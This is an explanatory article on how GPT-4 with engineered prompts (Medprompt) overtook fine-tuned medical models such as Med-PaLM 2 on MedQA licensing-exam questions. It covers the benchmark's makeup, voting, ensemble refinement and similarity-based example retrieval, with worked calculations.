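# How GPT-4 with engineered prompts overtook specialist medical models on licensing-exam questions

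## The exam questions and the two ways to adapt a model

Researchers test language models on MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues reported that GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no medical fine-tuning, answered 90.2% of the US test questions correctly with engineered prompts. The best earlier score was 86.5%, by Med-PaLM 2, a Google model that Singhal, Tu and colleagues trained further on medical questions and answers (*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, 2023).

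The result went against what Nori and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, call a "prevalent assumption" that a general model cannot match a specialist one without intensive training on the specialty. People had reason to believe this, because early language models were small and training them on biomedical papers gave them, in the team's words, an "unambiguous advantage" on biomedical tasks. Most work on medical benchmarks had taken that approach, and Med-PaLM 2 seemed to continue it at a larger scale.

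### The licensing exam

A doctor with an MD degree has to pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before practising independently in the United States. The exam dates from 1992, all 50 state medical boards accept it, and it has three parts, called Steps. According to the student brochure from USMLE (2024), Step 1 usually falls in the second year of medical school and has up to 280 questions on the basic sciences behind health, disease and treatment. USMLE now divides Step 1 into fourteen half-hour blocks, which leaves about 90 seconds a question. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge comes a year or two later, with up to 318 questions on caring for patients under supervision. Step 3 follows once the new doctor has started hospital training, and tests readiness to work unsupervised. It has up to 412 questions and 13 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a case.

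Candidates typically need to answer about 60% of questions correctly to pass, according to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*. The exact share differs between Steps and between versions of the same Step, and the simulations also count towards the Step 3 result. For Steps 2 and 3, the formal passing standard is a score on a three-digit scale, which a committee reviews every three or four years. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) announced a rise from 214 to 218. In 2024, 91% of first-time MD candidates from US and Canadian schools passed Step 1, according to USMLE's *Performance Data*. A model that scores 60% has therefore reached roughly the minimum expected of trainees, which is not evidence of expertise.

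Outside researchers cannot freely test a model on the live exam. The USMLE program treats its questions as confidential and copyrighted, and its *Overview* warns of legal action against anyone who reproduces them, even from memory. Researchers can use official practice material instead. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by an overlapping team, used 2,173 self-assessment questions bought from the exam's co-sponsor and 376 official sample questions. Researchers can also use unofficial material, which is easier to find in bulk.

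### What is in MedQA

For *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) scraped the US questions from three unofficial exam-preparation websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, and collected Chinese-language questions from mainland China and Taiwan. They describe the whole collection as a mix of real exam questions and mock tests. But when USMLE (2023), the exam's organiser, reviewed the database of US questions after early claims that ChatGPT could pass the exam, it identified the contents as third-party preparation material with no connection to the exam. Many papers label the US part of MedQA "USMLE", but the label describes only the style of the questions. USMLE also pointed out that studies of this kind leave out questions with pictures, heart sounds and simulated patients. Nori and colleagues found that 14.4% of questions in the official self-assessments refer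 to an image, chart or other media.

Jin and colleagues print a question about a 57-year-old man whose right arm and leg have been weak for two months and who keeps falling. His right forearm is wasted and has weak reflexes, and his right leg is stiff and has an abnormal foot reflex. Some relatives have had muscle or joint problems. The candidate must choose which of five options is most likely associated with the cause: the inherited immune-system marker HLA-B8, another such marker called HLA-DR2, a mutation in the gene SOD1, a mutation in the gene SMN1, or a viral infection.

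No option names a disease, so the candidate first has to recognise that wasting in one limb and stiffness in another suggest amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerves that control movement. The family history hints at an inherited form, which mutations in the SOD1 gene can cause. When the team sorted a random sample of 100 US questions, 98 had this form, a patient's case followed by a question about it, and the other two asked for a single fact.

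After removing duplicates, Jin and colleagues randomly split the 12,723 questions in the US part into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for checking choices during development and 1,273 for the final test. A random split can put questions from the same website, perhaps on the same disease and in much the same wording, in both the training and test sets, and removing duplicates does not necessarily prevent this.

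The US questions exist in a standard version with five options and a second version with four. Jin and colleagues made the second by deleting one wrong option at random from each question, to stay within fair-use law. The four-option version is easier. Blind guessing scores 25% on it instead of 20%, and in the March 2023 tests by Nori and colleagues, GPT-4 with no solved examples in its prompt scored 78.9% on it, compared with 74.7% on the five-option version. The 90.2% and the 86.5% are both four-option scores, so they are comparable in that respect, but some published MedQA scores are not comparable with either.

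The first scores were poor. Jin and colleagues gave their systems 18 medical textbooks to search, and the stronger systems passed the retrieved passages to a small language model. The best, BioBERT-Large, scored 36.7%, while a search engine with no language model scored 36.1%. Medical pretraining made little difference. BioBERT-Base, the general model BERT-Base with further training on biomedical papers, scored 34.1%, against 34.3% for BERT-Base. The search was much of the problem. Two doctors checked 100 questions and found no useful evidence in the retrieved passages for 68 of them, though a similar check found that the textbooks contained enough to answer 88% of questions.

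### The rest of MultiMedQA

MedQA later became part of MultiMedQA, a suite of medical question sets that Google researchers put together for the first Med-PaLM. Besides MedQA, Singhal and colleagues list these multiple-choice sets:

- MedMCQA draws on two Indian medical entrance exams, and models usually answer its 4,183 development questions. The full set has about 194,000 questions across 21 subjects, and Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, split it by exam instead of by question, which gives some protection against near-copies. It remains in use: *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, includes it and dates the exam questions to 1991–2022.
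- PubMedQA gives the model the abstract of a biomedical paper and asks a research question to which the answer is yes, no or maybe (500 questions).
- MMLU is a general collection of exams in 57 subjects, of which MultiMedQA takes six: clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine.

The MMLU sets are small, from 100 to 272 questions. Medical genetics has 100, so a single answer moves the score by one percentage point. MultiMedQA also has sets that call for long written answers, which people have to grade. The GPT-4 work did not include those sets.

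### Accuracy and error rate

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. The error rate is what remains:

error rate = 1 − accuracy

On 1,273 questions, 86.5% accuracy means about 172 wrong answers, and 90.2% means about 125. The gap is 3.7 percentage points, or roughly 47 questions. Getting 47 fewer questions wrong out of 172 is a 27% reduction in errors, which is the figure in the abstract by Nori and colleagues. Both numbers are correct, though 27% sounds much larger. The same gain in percentage points also gives a larger relative reduction as scores approach 100%. For example, going from 98% to 99% halves the error rate.

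Any score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. For a score near 90% on a set of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way.

### Changing the weights

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training and determine what text it produces from the text it receives. A team that wants better medical answers can train the model further to adjust its weights, or keep the weights as they are and change the text it gives the model.

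Pretraining on medical text adapts a model during the long first stage, when it learns from raw documents. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, but this stage requires an enormous amount of text and computing. Jin and colleagues did not try it with their textbooks, which contained only 12 to 15 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas typical pretraining collections contain billions.

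Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually with the desired answers attached. To make Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, Google's general model, on the 10,178 MedQA training questions, 182,822 questions from MedMCQA and 64 examples of long-form answers. MedQA and MedMCQA each made up 37.5% of the training mixture despite their different sizes, so an individual MedQA question carried about 18 times the weight of a MedMCQA one. They also trained a variant on multiple-choice questions only, which did even better on the multiple-choice tests.

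Fine-tuning needs far less data than pretraining, but someone has to produce the answers, and the team needs computing power and a way to update the model's weights. The training also has to be repeated for each new model. Google adapted PaLM to make the first Med-PaLM, then had to train again when PaLM 2 arrived. Most of the work comes up front, though, and a fine-tuned model can answer from a short prompt without examples.

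### Changing the input

A prompt is the text a model receives. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt for the ALS question would contain only a line of instruction, the case and the options. Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way in March 2023 and constrained it to reply with one of the option letters. Zero-shot prompting needs no training data and only one short call to the model for each question.

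Few-shot prompting puts a few solved questions, often five, before the new one. The model picks up the format and something of the task from them, but its weights stay the same and the effect ends with the prompt. The method needs only a handful of examples, although every call must include them and the choice of examples can change the score.

A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before it gives an answer. On the ALS question, it would note the mixed signs, name the disease, consider the family history and then choose SOD1. The model generates each new word from the text so far, including its own, so writing down the diagnosis can influence which gene it chooses. A prompt can ask for this reasoning directly, with a phrase such as "think step by step", or show solved examples that include their reasoning. A panel of clinicians wrote such examples for the first Med-PaLM, which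 took skill and time. The model also has to produce a paragraph instead of a letter. When Nori and colleagues tried the instruction alone with GPT-4 on official sample questions, it did not help.

Sampling several answers makes use of the randomness in how a model generates text. A setting called temperature controls how often the model departs from its most likely next token. When it is above zero, the same question can produce different reasoning and a different answer letter each time. The simplest way to use this variation, called self-consistency, is to ask the question repeatedly and take the most common answer. If five attempts at the ALS question gave SOD1 three times and two other options once each, the final answer would be SOD1. Voting needs no further medical data, but it multiplies the number of model calls per question. Singhal and colleagues used 11 samples for self-consistency,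 and 44 for a more elaborate scheme in which Med-PaLM 2 read its own earlier attempts. Medprompt, the method behind GPT-4's 90.2%, uses five. Over the whole MedQA test, five calls per question add up to about 6,400, compared with 56,000 at 44 per question.

Google combined the two routes in Med-PaLM 2, which used both fine-tuned weights and heavy sampling. A team that leaves the weights unchanged can still use medical data. Medprompt takes its solved examples from the benchmark's training questions, which for MedQA are the same pool that Google used for fine-tuning. GPT-4 received a few of these examples at a time in its prompt, while Med-PaLM 2 had already been trained on them.

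## The specialist models and plain GPT-4 before November 2023

### Small models trained on biomedical papers

Until late 2022, the highest MedQA scores came from fairly small models trained on biomedical text. PubMedBERT, a Microsoft model with about 100 million weights, was trained only on biomedical papers and scored 38.1% on the four-option questions. PubMedGPT, a Stanford model with 2.7 billion weights, later renamed BioMedLM, was trained on the same kind of text and scored 50.3%. GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size as PubMedGPT, scored 33.3%. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) lists these results. The 17-point gap between PubMedGPT and GPT-Neo is large for models of equal size, though the training text may not be the only difference between them, since different teams built them.

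The likely reason is that a small model has limited capacity. Medicine makes up a small part of ordinary web text, so a general model with 2.7 billion weights uses most of its capacity on other subjects. Training on biomedical papers leaves more room for diseases, drugs and the way researchers write about them. Biomedical training did not always help. In tests by Jin and colleagues, BioBERT-Base did no better than BERT-Base. But BioBERT was trained on general English first, whereas PubMedBERT and PubMedGPT were trained on biomedical text from the start.

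BioGPT, another Microsoft model trained on biomedical papers, did best on PubMedQA, scoring 78.2%. A larger version later reached 81.0%, which plain GPT-4 did not match in 2023. Specialist models kept their advantage longest on this test.

### What changed with larger general models

Google trained three versions of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, news, code and social media conversations, so their scores show the effect of size clearly. Singhal and colleagues gave each version five solved MedQA questions in the prompt. The version with 8 billion weights scored 25.7%, about the same as guessing. The version with 62 billion scored 40.9%, and the one with 540 billion scored 58.9%. The largest PaLM beat PubMedGPT by more than eight points without specialist medical training. It had 200 times as many weights, and a general collection of text as large as PaLM's contains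 a good deal of medicine.

OpenAI's models were improving in the same way. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, first tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 46.0%, slightly above the best fine-tuned BERT-type model's 44.6%.

They then turned to Codex, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. They put five solved questions with written reasoning in the prompt, sampled 100 chains of thought for each test question and chose the most common answer. This gave 60.2%, about ten points above PubMedGPT. The team described the result as reaching the passing score, but it is only two or three questions above a 60% pass mark, and the margin of error is about 2.7 points either way. The method required more than 127,000 sampled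 answers for the whole test.

A medical expert on the team read 50 of InstructGPT's chains of thought, 16 of which led to the right answer. The expert found at least one correct reasoning step in 70% of them and at least one incorrect step in 62%. Many chains had both. This helps explain why voting works. If the model has much of the relevant knowledge but makes different mistakes each time, the mistakes will tend to produce several different wrong answers, while the sound chains lead to the same one.

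Liévin and colleagues also noticed that when InstructGPT answered directly, it chose options C and D too often and A too rarely. They suggested shuffling the options as a possible remedy, and Medprompt later did so.

### Med-PaLM and the two scores near 67%

Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA. Some accounts give its score as 67.6%, but that was the score of a different model, which had no medical training.

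That model, Flan-PaLM, is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on a large collection of general tasks, each phrased as an instruction. Its only medical help was in the prompt. With five examples in the prompt, the 540-billion-weight version scored 60.3%, and adding the clinicians' chains of thought to the examples left the score unchanged. When Singhal and colleagues sampled 11 chains for each question and took a vote, the score rose to 67.6%. The same change lowered the PubMedQA score from 79.0% to 75.2%.

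Agreement between the samples also helped indicate which answers were likely to be correct. In a separate test with 41 samples per question, the model skipped the questions on which its samples agreed least. When it skipped 45% of the questions, its accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

Flan-PaLM did much worse on ordinary health questions. A panel of clinicians judged only 61.9% of its long answers in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by other clinicians. The team developed Med-PaLM to close that gap, using a method they call instruction prompt tuning.

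The method leaves all 540 billion weights as they are. It adds 100 artificial tokens to the start of every prompt. The model converts each ordinary token into a long list of numbers before doing anything else with it. The artificial tokens have no words behind them and consist only of the numbers, 18,432 for each token. Training works as follows:

1. The team sets the numbers at random.
2. The model receives the artificial tokens, then a normal written prompt with instructions and perhaps some examples, then a question.
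3. The training program compares the model's output with an answer written by a clinician, and adjusts the artificial tokens to make that answer more likely.
4. After 200 rounds of this, the tokens stay fixed and go in front of every new prompt.

Training changes only 1.84 million numbers, equal to about 0.0003% of the model's size, and needs very little data. Five clinicians in the US and the UK wrote model answers to consumer health questions and discarded the questions for which they could not produce an ideal answer. This left 40 examples according to the 2022 paper, but 65 according to the journal version, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023). A clinician then compared the outputs of several training runs and picked the best run.

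This worked well for long answers. Agreement with scientific consensus rose to 92.6%, and the share of potentially harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 5.9%, close to the clinicians' 5.7%. However, 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect or inappropriate material, slightly more than Flan-PaLM's 16.1% and far more than the clinicians' 1.4%.

None of this involved exam questions. The 67.2% on MedQA comes from a preliminary experiment in the appendix to the 2022 paper, in which the team trained a separate set of artificial tokens on multiple-choice examples written by clinicians. With chain of thought and voting, the resulting model got about five fewer questions right than Flan-PaLM without the extra tokens, a difference far too small to be meaningful. The abstract of the Med-PaLM 2 paper reports this variant's score as Med-PaLM's, although the clinicians rated long answers from a different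 model.

| Model | Medical training | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM with 11-sample voting | None | 67.6% |
| Med-PaLM variant for multiple-choice questions, with voting | Artificial tokens trained on multiple-choice examples | 67.2% |
| Med-PaLM as rated by clinicians | Artificial tokens trained on 40 or 65 long answers | Not the model behind either figure |

At the end of 2022, Google's best MedQA score came from a generalist model, and light medical tuning had not measurably improved that score.

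### How Google trained Med-PaLM 2

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023. It differs from Med-PaLM in its base model, training and prompting. The base model was PaLM 2, which did better than PaLM on general tests. The team fine-tuned the model itself instead of adding artificial tokens before the input, as it had for Med-PaLM.

The training data came from five sets, and the team chose the proportions by experiment:

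| Training set | Type of question | Examples | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US exam style | 10,178 | 37.5% |
| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams | 182,822 | 37.5% |
| HealthSearchQA | Common web searches about health | 45 | 17.6% |
| LiveQA | Questions sent to a medical library | 10 | 3.9% |
| MedicationQA | Questions about medicines | 9 | 3.5% |

The last three sets have only 64 examples in total but make up a quarter of the mixture. Each of these long answers counted for roughly 100 times as much as a MedQA question and about 1,900 times as much as a MedMCQA question. Google wanted one model that could pass exams and write good answers for patients, and without this weighting the exam questions would have far outweighed the long answers. Singhal and colleagues call the model trained on this mixture the unified model.

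The unified model scored 79.7% on MedQA with five solved examples in the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting with a vote across 11 sampled answers raised this to 83.7%, and a new method called ensemble refinement raised it to 85.4%.

### Ensemble refinement, step by step

A plain vote uses only the answer letters and ignores the reasoning behind them. Ensemble refinement puts the reasoning back into the prompt:

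1. The model receives a few solved examples with chains of thought, followed by the test question. It answers 11 times with some randomness, so that the explanations and answers vary.
2. A program joins the 11 explanations and answers together and adds them to the original prompt and question. The model then writes a new explanation and a new answer.
3. The model repeats the second step 33 times, each time with the same 11 earlier attempts in the prompt.
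4. The most common of the 33 new answers becomes the final one.

Suppose that, on the question about the man with a wasted arm and a stiff leg, six of the first 11 attempts answer SMN1 and five answer SOD1. A plain vote would give SMN1, which is wrong. Mutations in SMN1 cause a disease that wastes the muscles without making them stiff, and some of the five SOD1 explanations may mention this. With those explanations in its prompt, the model could choose SOD1 in the second stage despite the vote.

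It is less certain that this is what usually happens. Ensemble refinement improved on the plain vote by 1.7 points, or about 22 questions, but it used 44 samples per question instead of 11. A fair test of the second stage would compare it with a plain vote over 44 samples, which the results by prompting method don't include. On the professional medicine questions from MMLU, the unified model scored lower with ensemble refinement (92.3%) than with five plain examples (95.2%).

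Ensemble refinement also takes a lot of computation. Each of the 33 second-stage prompts has to include all 11 earlier explanations, which makes it much longer than the first 11 prompts. Singhal and colleagues give the amount of computation as their reason for using the method only on multiple-choice tests.

### The model behind the 86.5%

The 86.5% score came from a separate variant that the team trained without the long answers. The paper's results section describes this variant as fine-tuned only on MedQA, while the methods section mentions a variant trained on multiple-choice questions in general. The 86.5% is also the best result across prompting methods, so it does not continue the series of 79.7%, 83.7% and 85.4%, in which only the prompting changed.

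The paper's other main finding concerns the unified model, which scored 85.4% on MedQA. Physicians compared its answers to 1,066 consumer health questions with answers written by other physicians, and preferred the model's on eight of nine measures. On a smaller set of 140 questions, the model's answers were more than twice as long as the physicians', which may have helped. The paper reports both findings under the name Med-PaLM 2, which makes it easy to mistake them for the results of one model.

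### GPT-4 with simple prompts

On 20 March 2023, six days after Google's announcement, Nori and colleagues published their first study of GPT-4 on medical questions. To see how well the model did without special effort, they copied the basic prompt wording from the Med-PaLM work and tried it with no examples and with five. For each question, they drew the five examples at random from the rest of the same test set. They used neither written reasoning nor voting.

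Five examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's MedQA score from 78.9% to 81.4%. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 50.8% without examples and 53.6% with five. With five examples each, GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by nearly 28 points, much more than any gain prompting had produced on this test.

GPT-4 did similarly well on the official practice material, which is a better guide to the real exam. It scored 83.8% on the self-assessment questions with no examples in the prompt and 86.7% with five. On the official sample questions, it scored 84.3% and 86.7% under the same two conditions. The paper's introduction describes both 86.7% scores as zero-shot, but its results tables show that the prompts included five examples. The team used a version of GPT-4 that could not process images, but kept the questions that referred to them. The model still scored about 70% on those questions in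 the self-assessments, because the text often contained enough information to answer them.

The study also includes GPT-4-base, which is GPT-4 after the first of its two training phases. In the first phase, the model learned to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In the second, OpenAI used people's ratings of its answers to train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful or biased output. OpenAI did not release GPT-4-base to the public, but Nori and colleagues, who included an OpenAI researcher, had access to it and added its results in April.

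GPT-4-base scored 84.5% on MedQA with no examples and 86.1% with five. The second phase had therefore lowered GPT-4's score on this test by about five points, although OpenAI's own experiments had found no harm to the exam results it checked. The five-example score was about five questions short of Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%, well within the margin of error. A general model had practically matched the best specialist using five random examples and one short answer per question, although hardly anyone had access to GPT-4-base.

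Results on the other multiple-choice tests were mixed. The percentages below are the best scores that Singhal and colleagues report for Med-PaLM 2 with any prompting, and the better of the zero-shot and five-shot scores that Nori and colleagues report for each of the two GPT-4 models.

| Test | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.5 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| MedMCQA | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.7 |
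| PubMedQA | 81.8 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 88.7 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| MMLU medical genetics | 92.0 | 92.0 | 97.0 |
| MMLU anatomy | 84.4 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 95.2 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| MMLU college biology | 95.8 | 95.1 | 97.2 |
| MMLU college medicine | 83.2 | 76.9 | 80.9 |

Med-PaLM 2 beat the public GPT-4 on seven of the nine tests. It beat GPT-4-base on four, lost on four and tied on one. Many of these gaps are small, and several of the tests have fewer than 200 questions.

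The comparison also favours Med-PaLM 2, since its column includes heavy sampling and the GPT-4 columns do not. Nori and colleagues made a more even comparison by running the public GPT-4 on MedQA with the same five clinician-chosen examples that Google used in its prompts. With no voting for either model, GPT-4 scored 82.3% and the unified Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned on more than 190,000 medical exam questions, scored 79.7%. Most of Med-PaLM 2's lead over GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 seems to have come from the way Google prompted it.

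### Two prompting tests that found little

Nori and colleagues thought it very likely that careful prompting or fine-tuning would raise GPT-4's scores, but the two prompting ideas they tried in the same study had little effect.

The first was the instruction to think step by step, which did not help on the official sample questions. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning in one call, then received it back with a request for a final answer. The team gave no score for this test, but the result fitted earlier evidence. A single chain of thought had not helped Flan-PaLM on MedQA, and Liévin and colleagues had tried five wordings on InstructGPT that averaged 46.1%, compared with 46.0% for a direct answer.

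The second test compared randomly drawn examples with the solved questions that clinicians had helped to choose for the first Med-PaLM paper. On the four-option MedQA questions, GPT-4 scored 82.3% with the clinicians' examples and 81.4% with the random ones. On MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the five-option version of MedQA, it scored 0.4 to 1.0 points higher with the random examples. The team called the differences negligible and concluded that the newest models may not need examples chosen by experts.

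Both experiments were limited, and the first covered only 376 questions and one form of wording. Still, they gave readers in March 2023 little reason to expect much from written reasoning or better examples. Voting looked more promising, since it had added seven points to Flan-PaLM's score, but nobody had yet published a test of it with GPT-4 on MedQA. The study also didn't try matching the examples to each question. The clinicians had picked one fixed set for all of MedQA, and the random draws ignored the questions' content.

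## How Medprompt chooses examples and writes their reasoning

For each question GPT-4 has to answer, Medprompt picks five similar solved questions as examples, a method called dynamic few-shot selection. Each example includes a chain of thought that GPT-4 wrote itself.

Medical researchers had chosen examples by similarity before Medprompt. In *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (2022), researchers gave GPT-3 the most similar training examples when it extracted names and relationships from biomedical text. *Large Language Models Leverage External Knowledge to Extend Clinical Insight* (2023) describes a system that searched a bank of 381,149 questions for China's medical licensing exam and retrieved similar ones by matching words. One version kept only the examples that the model had answered correctly, and Medprompt has a similar check.

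### Building the store of solved questions

The preparation takes place once, before GPT-4 answers any test questions. For MedQA, the raw material is the benchmark's 10,178 training questions. Each goes through three steps:

1. An embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, converts the question into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length.
2. GPT-4 receives the question and its options, writes a chain of thought and ends with an answer letter.
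3. A program compares the letter with the answer key. If they match, it stores the vector and the reasoning with the question and answer. If they don't, it discards the question.

An embedding model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. In the MedQA test set, the patient's case averages 100 words over about seven sentences, according to *EXCISE* (2026), and the model compresses all of it into one vector. Two cases may get similar vectors because they involve the same disease, or because both describe a middle-aged man with a weak arm.

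Nori and colleagues describe the second step in two ways. In their algorithm and prompt template, GPT-4 works out the answer unaided, but in a background passage and a figure caption, it receives the correct answer with the question. The third step makes sense only if GPT-4 works unaided, because a model that has seen the answer will nearly always repeat it. Some later teams did show the model the answer. Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), in *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*, rebuilt Medprompt with open models and gave the correct option to the model that wrote the stored reasoning. This avoids losing hard questions, but it also means that a matching answer is no evidence of sound reasoning.

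The Medprompt paper does not report how many questions failed the check. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored about 79% on the MedQA test. If it did about as well on the training questions, roughly 2,000 of them would have failed at the first attempt. The team also reordered the options and had GPT-4 write new reasoning for each order, so some of these would have passed on a later attempt. The questions left out of the store were mostly the ones GPT-4 found hardest, so the store has the fewest examples of the kind of question GPT-4 most needs help with.

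### Finding the nearest examples

When a test question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector, and a program compares this with every vector in the store. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The published algorithm ranks questions by distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so ranking by similarity gives the same order.

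Suppose that vectors had only three numbers, and that the question about the man with a wasted arm and a stiff leg had the vector (2, 2, 1), whose length is 3. The store contains three invented questions:

| Stored question | Vector | Length | Dot product | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman has wasted hands and stiff legs. Which nerve cells are dying? | (3, 6, 2) | 7 | 20 | 20/21 = 0.95 |
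| A man's right arm and leg suddenly become weak. Which artery is blocked? | (2, 3, 6) | 7 | 16 | 16/21 = 0.76 |
| A child has a fever and a rash. Which virus is responsible? | (2, −1, 2) | 3 | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

For the first question, the dot product is 2×3 + 2×6 + 1×2 = 20, and the lengths multiply to 3 × 7 = 21. If the prompt had room for two examples, the program would choose the first two. The reasoning in the first would be directly useful because it would explain why wasting with stiffness suggests ALS. The second patient also has weakness on the right side, but he has had a stroke. His case might help GPT-4 rule out a stroke, or might distract it.

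Medprompt takes the five questions most similar to the test question and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning and answers. It adds the test question and its options at the end. GPT-4 then writes a chain of thought for the test question in the same form.

The choice of embedding model seems to matter little. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues tried four, with vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers, and had an 8-billion-weight medical model answer the questions. MedQA scores ranged from 67.2% to 70.2%, and no embedding model was best on all four tests. A version of PubMedBERT with 109 million weights came within 0.6 points of a general embedding model with 7 billion. Adding another model to re-sort the retrieved examples did not consistently improve scores.

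### What the answer check misses

The check removes reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. GPT-4 uses its examples as a guide, so a confident explanation of the wrong diagnosis could mislead it on a similar case. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that faulty reasoning still gets through if it ends on the right answer, because the check looks only at the final letter.

With four options, a blind guess would pass one time in four. If GPT-4 guessed on three different orderings of the options, at least one guess would be right 58% of the time. GPT-4 rarely guesses blindly, but its reasoning may be partly wrong, as InstructGPT's often was in the study by Liévin and colleagues. The Medprompt paper does not report that any expert read GPT-4's stored explanations.

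One explanation that the paper presents as an example of good reasoning by GPT-4 seems to contain an error of this kind. In the question, a 22-year-old marathon runner has pain on the right side of his ribs during long runs, and an examination finds an "exhalation dysfunction" at the fourth and fifth ribs. The candidate must choose the most useful muscle for correcting it: the anterior scalene, latissimus dorsi, pectoralis minor or quadratus lumborum.

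GPT-4 first names a muscle between the ribs that is not among the options. It then chooses the pectoralis minor, a chest muscle, on the grounds that it attaches to the third to fifth ribs and can pull them down during exhalation when the shoulder blade is fixed. The answer is right, but in standard anatomy the muscle lifts those ribs when the shoulder blade is fixed, which is why it helps this patient, whose ribs are stuck in the lowered position. The explanation would still pass the check and could then appear in the prompt for another question about ribs.

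A stricter system could compare stored examples with one another. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (2026), which is about suggesting questions that a search system can answer, describes how faulty responses can "poison" a store of examples. Its method approximates a majority vote among an example's close neighbours before relying on it. The key already settles the answers to exam questions, so the method would need to be adapted to compare the reasoning.

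### GPT-4's reasoning against the clinicians'

Nori and colleagues also compared GPT-4's explanations with those that clinicians had written for Google's prompts. In each test, the prompt had five fixed examples, and GPT-4 answered each MedQA question once. It scored 83.8% with the clinicians' explanations and 86.9% with its own.

The difference is about 39 questions, more than chance would usually produce on a test of this size. In March 2023, GPT-4 had scored 82.3% with Google's example questions without written reasoning, so the clinicians' explanations may have added only a percentage point or two. With its own explanations, and without retrieval or voting, GPT-4 answered about five more questions correctly than Med-PaLM 2 did in its best result.

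The team offers two possible reasons. GPT-4's explanations may suit its own strengths and weaknesses better than a person's would. The clinicians' examples may also contain assumptions that don't hold for every MedQA question, while GPT-4's reasoning may be more neutral and so apply more widely.

The test cannot show which of these is right, or whether the cause is simply length. The team notes that GPT-4's explanations were longer and more detailed. On the rib question, the clinicians' explanation is 28 words long, and its only medical point is that the pectoralis minor is the one option that originates from the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4's is about 70 words long and discusses what the muscle does. Longer examples may lead GPT-4 to write more steps when it answers the test question. If so, clinicians might have done just as well by writing more. To find out, the team could have asked GPT-4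 for 30-word explanations or clinicians for 70-word ones. The team also tested only one set of five examples each from GPT-4 and the clinicians, so an unusually good or bad example could have affected the result.

In the rib question, the clinicians' short explanation is correct, while GPT-4's longer one gets the muscle's action backwards. That makes it hard to argue that GPT-4's reasoning worked better because it was more accurate. Examples can apparently help by showing the model how to work through a question even when some of the medicine in them is wrong, though one example is weak evidence for this.

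Bayarri-Planas and colleagues later changed which model wrote the reasoning while keeping the stored questions the same. Their 8-billion-weight model scored 68.3% on MedQA with explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, a larger general model, and 72.0% with explanations by DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. On their other three tests, the two sets of explanations gave scores within a point of each other. With its own reasoning and a smaller set of stored questions, the 8-billion-weight model scored 69.6% on MedQA. A model can therefore do at least as well with another model's reasoning as with its own, which counts somewhat against the idea that the explanations have to suit the model. But the DeepSeek-R1 examples included its full working as well as its final answer, so length may explain this result too.

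### Nearest examples against random ones

The clearest test of retrieval is in *OpenMedLM* (Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues, 2024), which used Yi 34B, an open general model. The model was first given a fixed set of randomly chosen examples, then the five training questions nearest to each test question. The examples included reasoning in both cases, without voting.

| Test | Fixed random examples | Five nearest examples | Gain in points |
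|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 66.6% | 69.5% | 2.9 |
| MedMCQA | 59.2% | 65.7% | 6.5 |
| PubMedQA | 68.2% | 72.4% | 4.2 |
| MMLU medical subjects | 75.2% | 78.7% | 3.5 |

The gain on MedMCQA is more than twice the gain on MedQA. MedMCQA has 18 times as many training questions, and they are much shorter, averaging 13.6 words after the clean-up in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). A short question often depends on a single fact, and a large training set is more likely to contain another question about that fact. A long MedQA case shares its details with fewer other questions.

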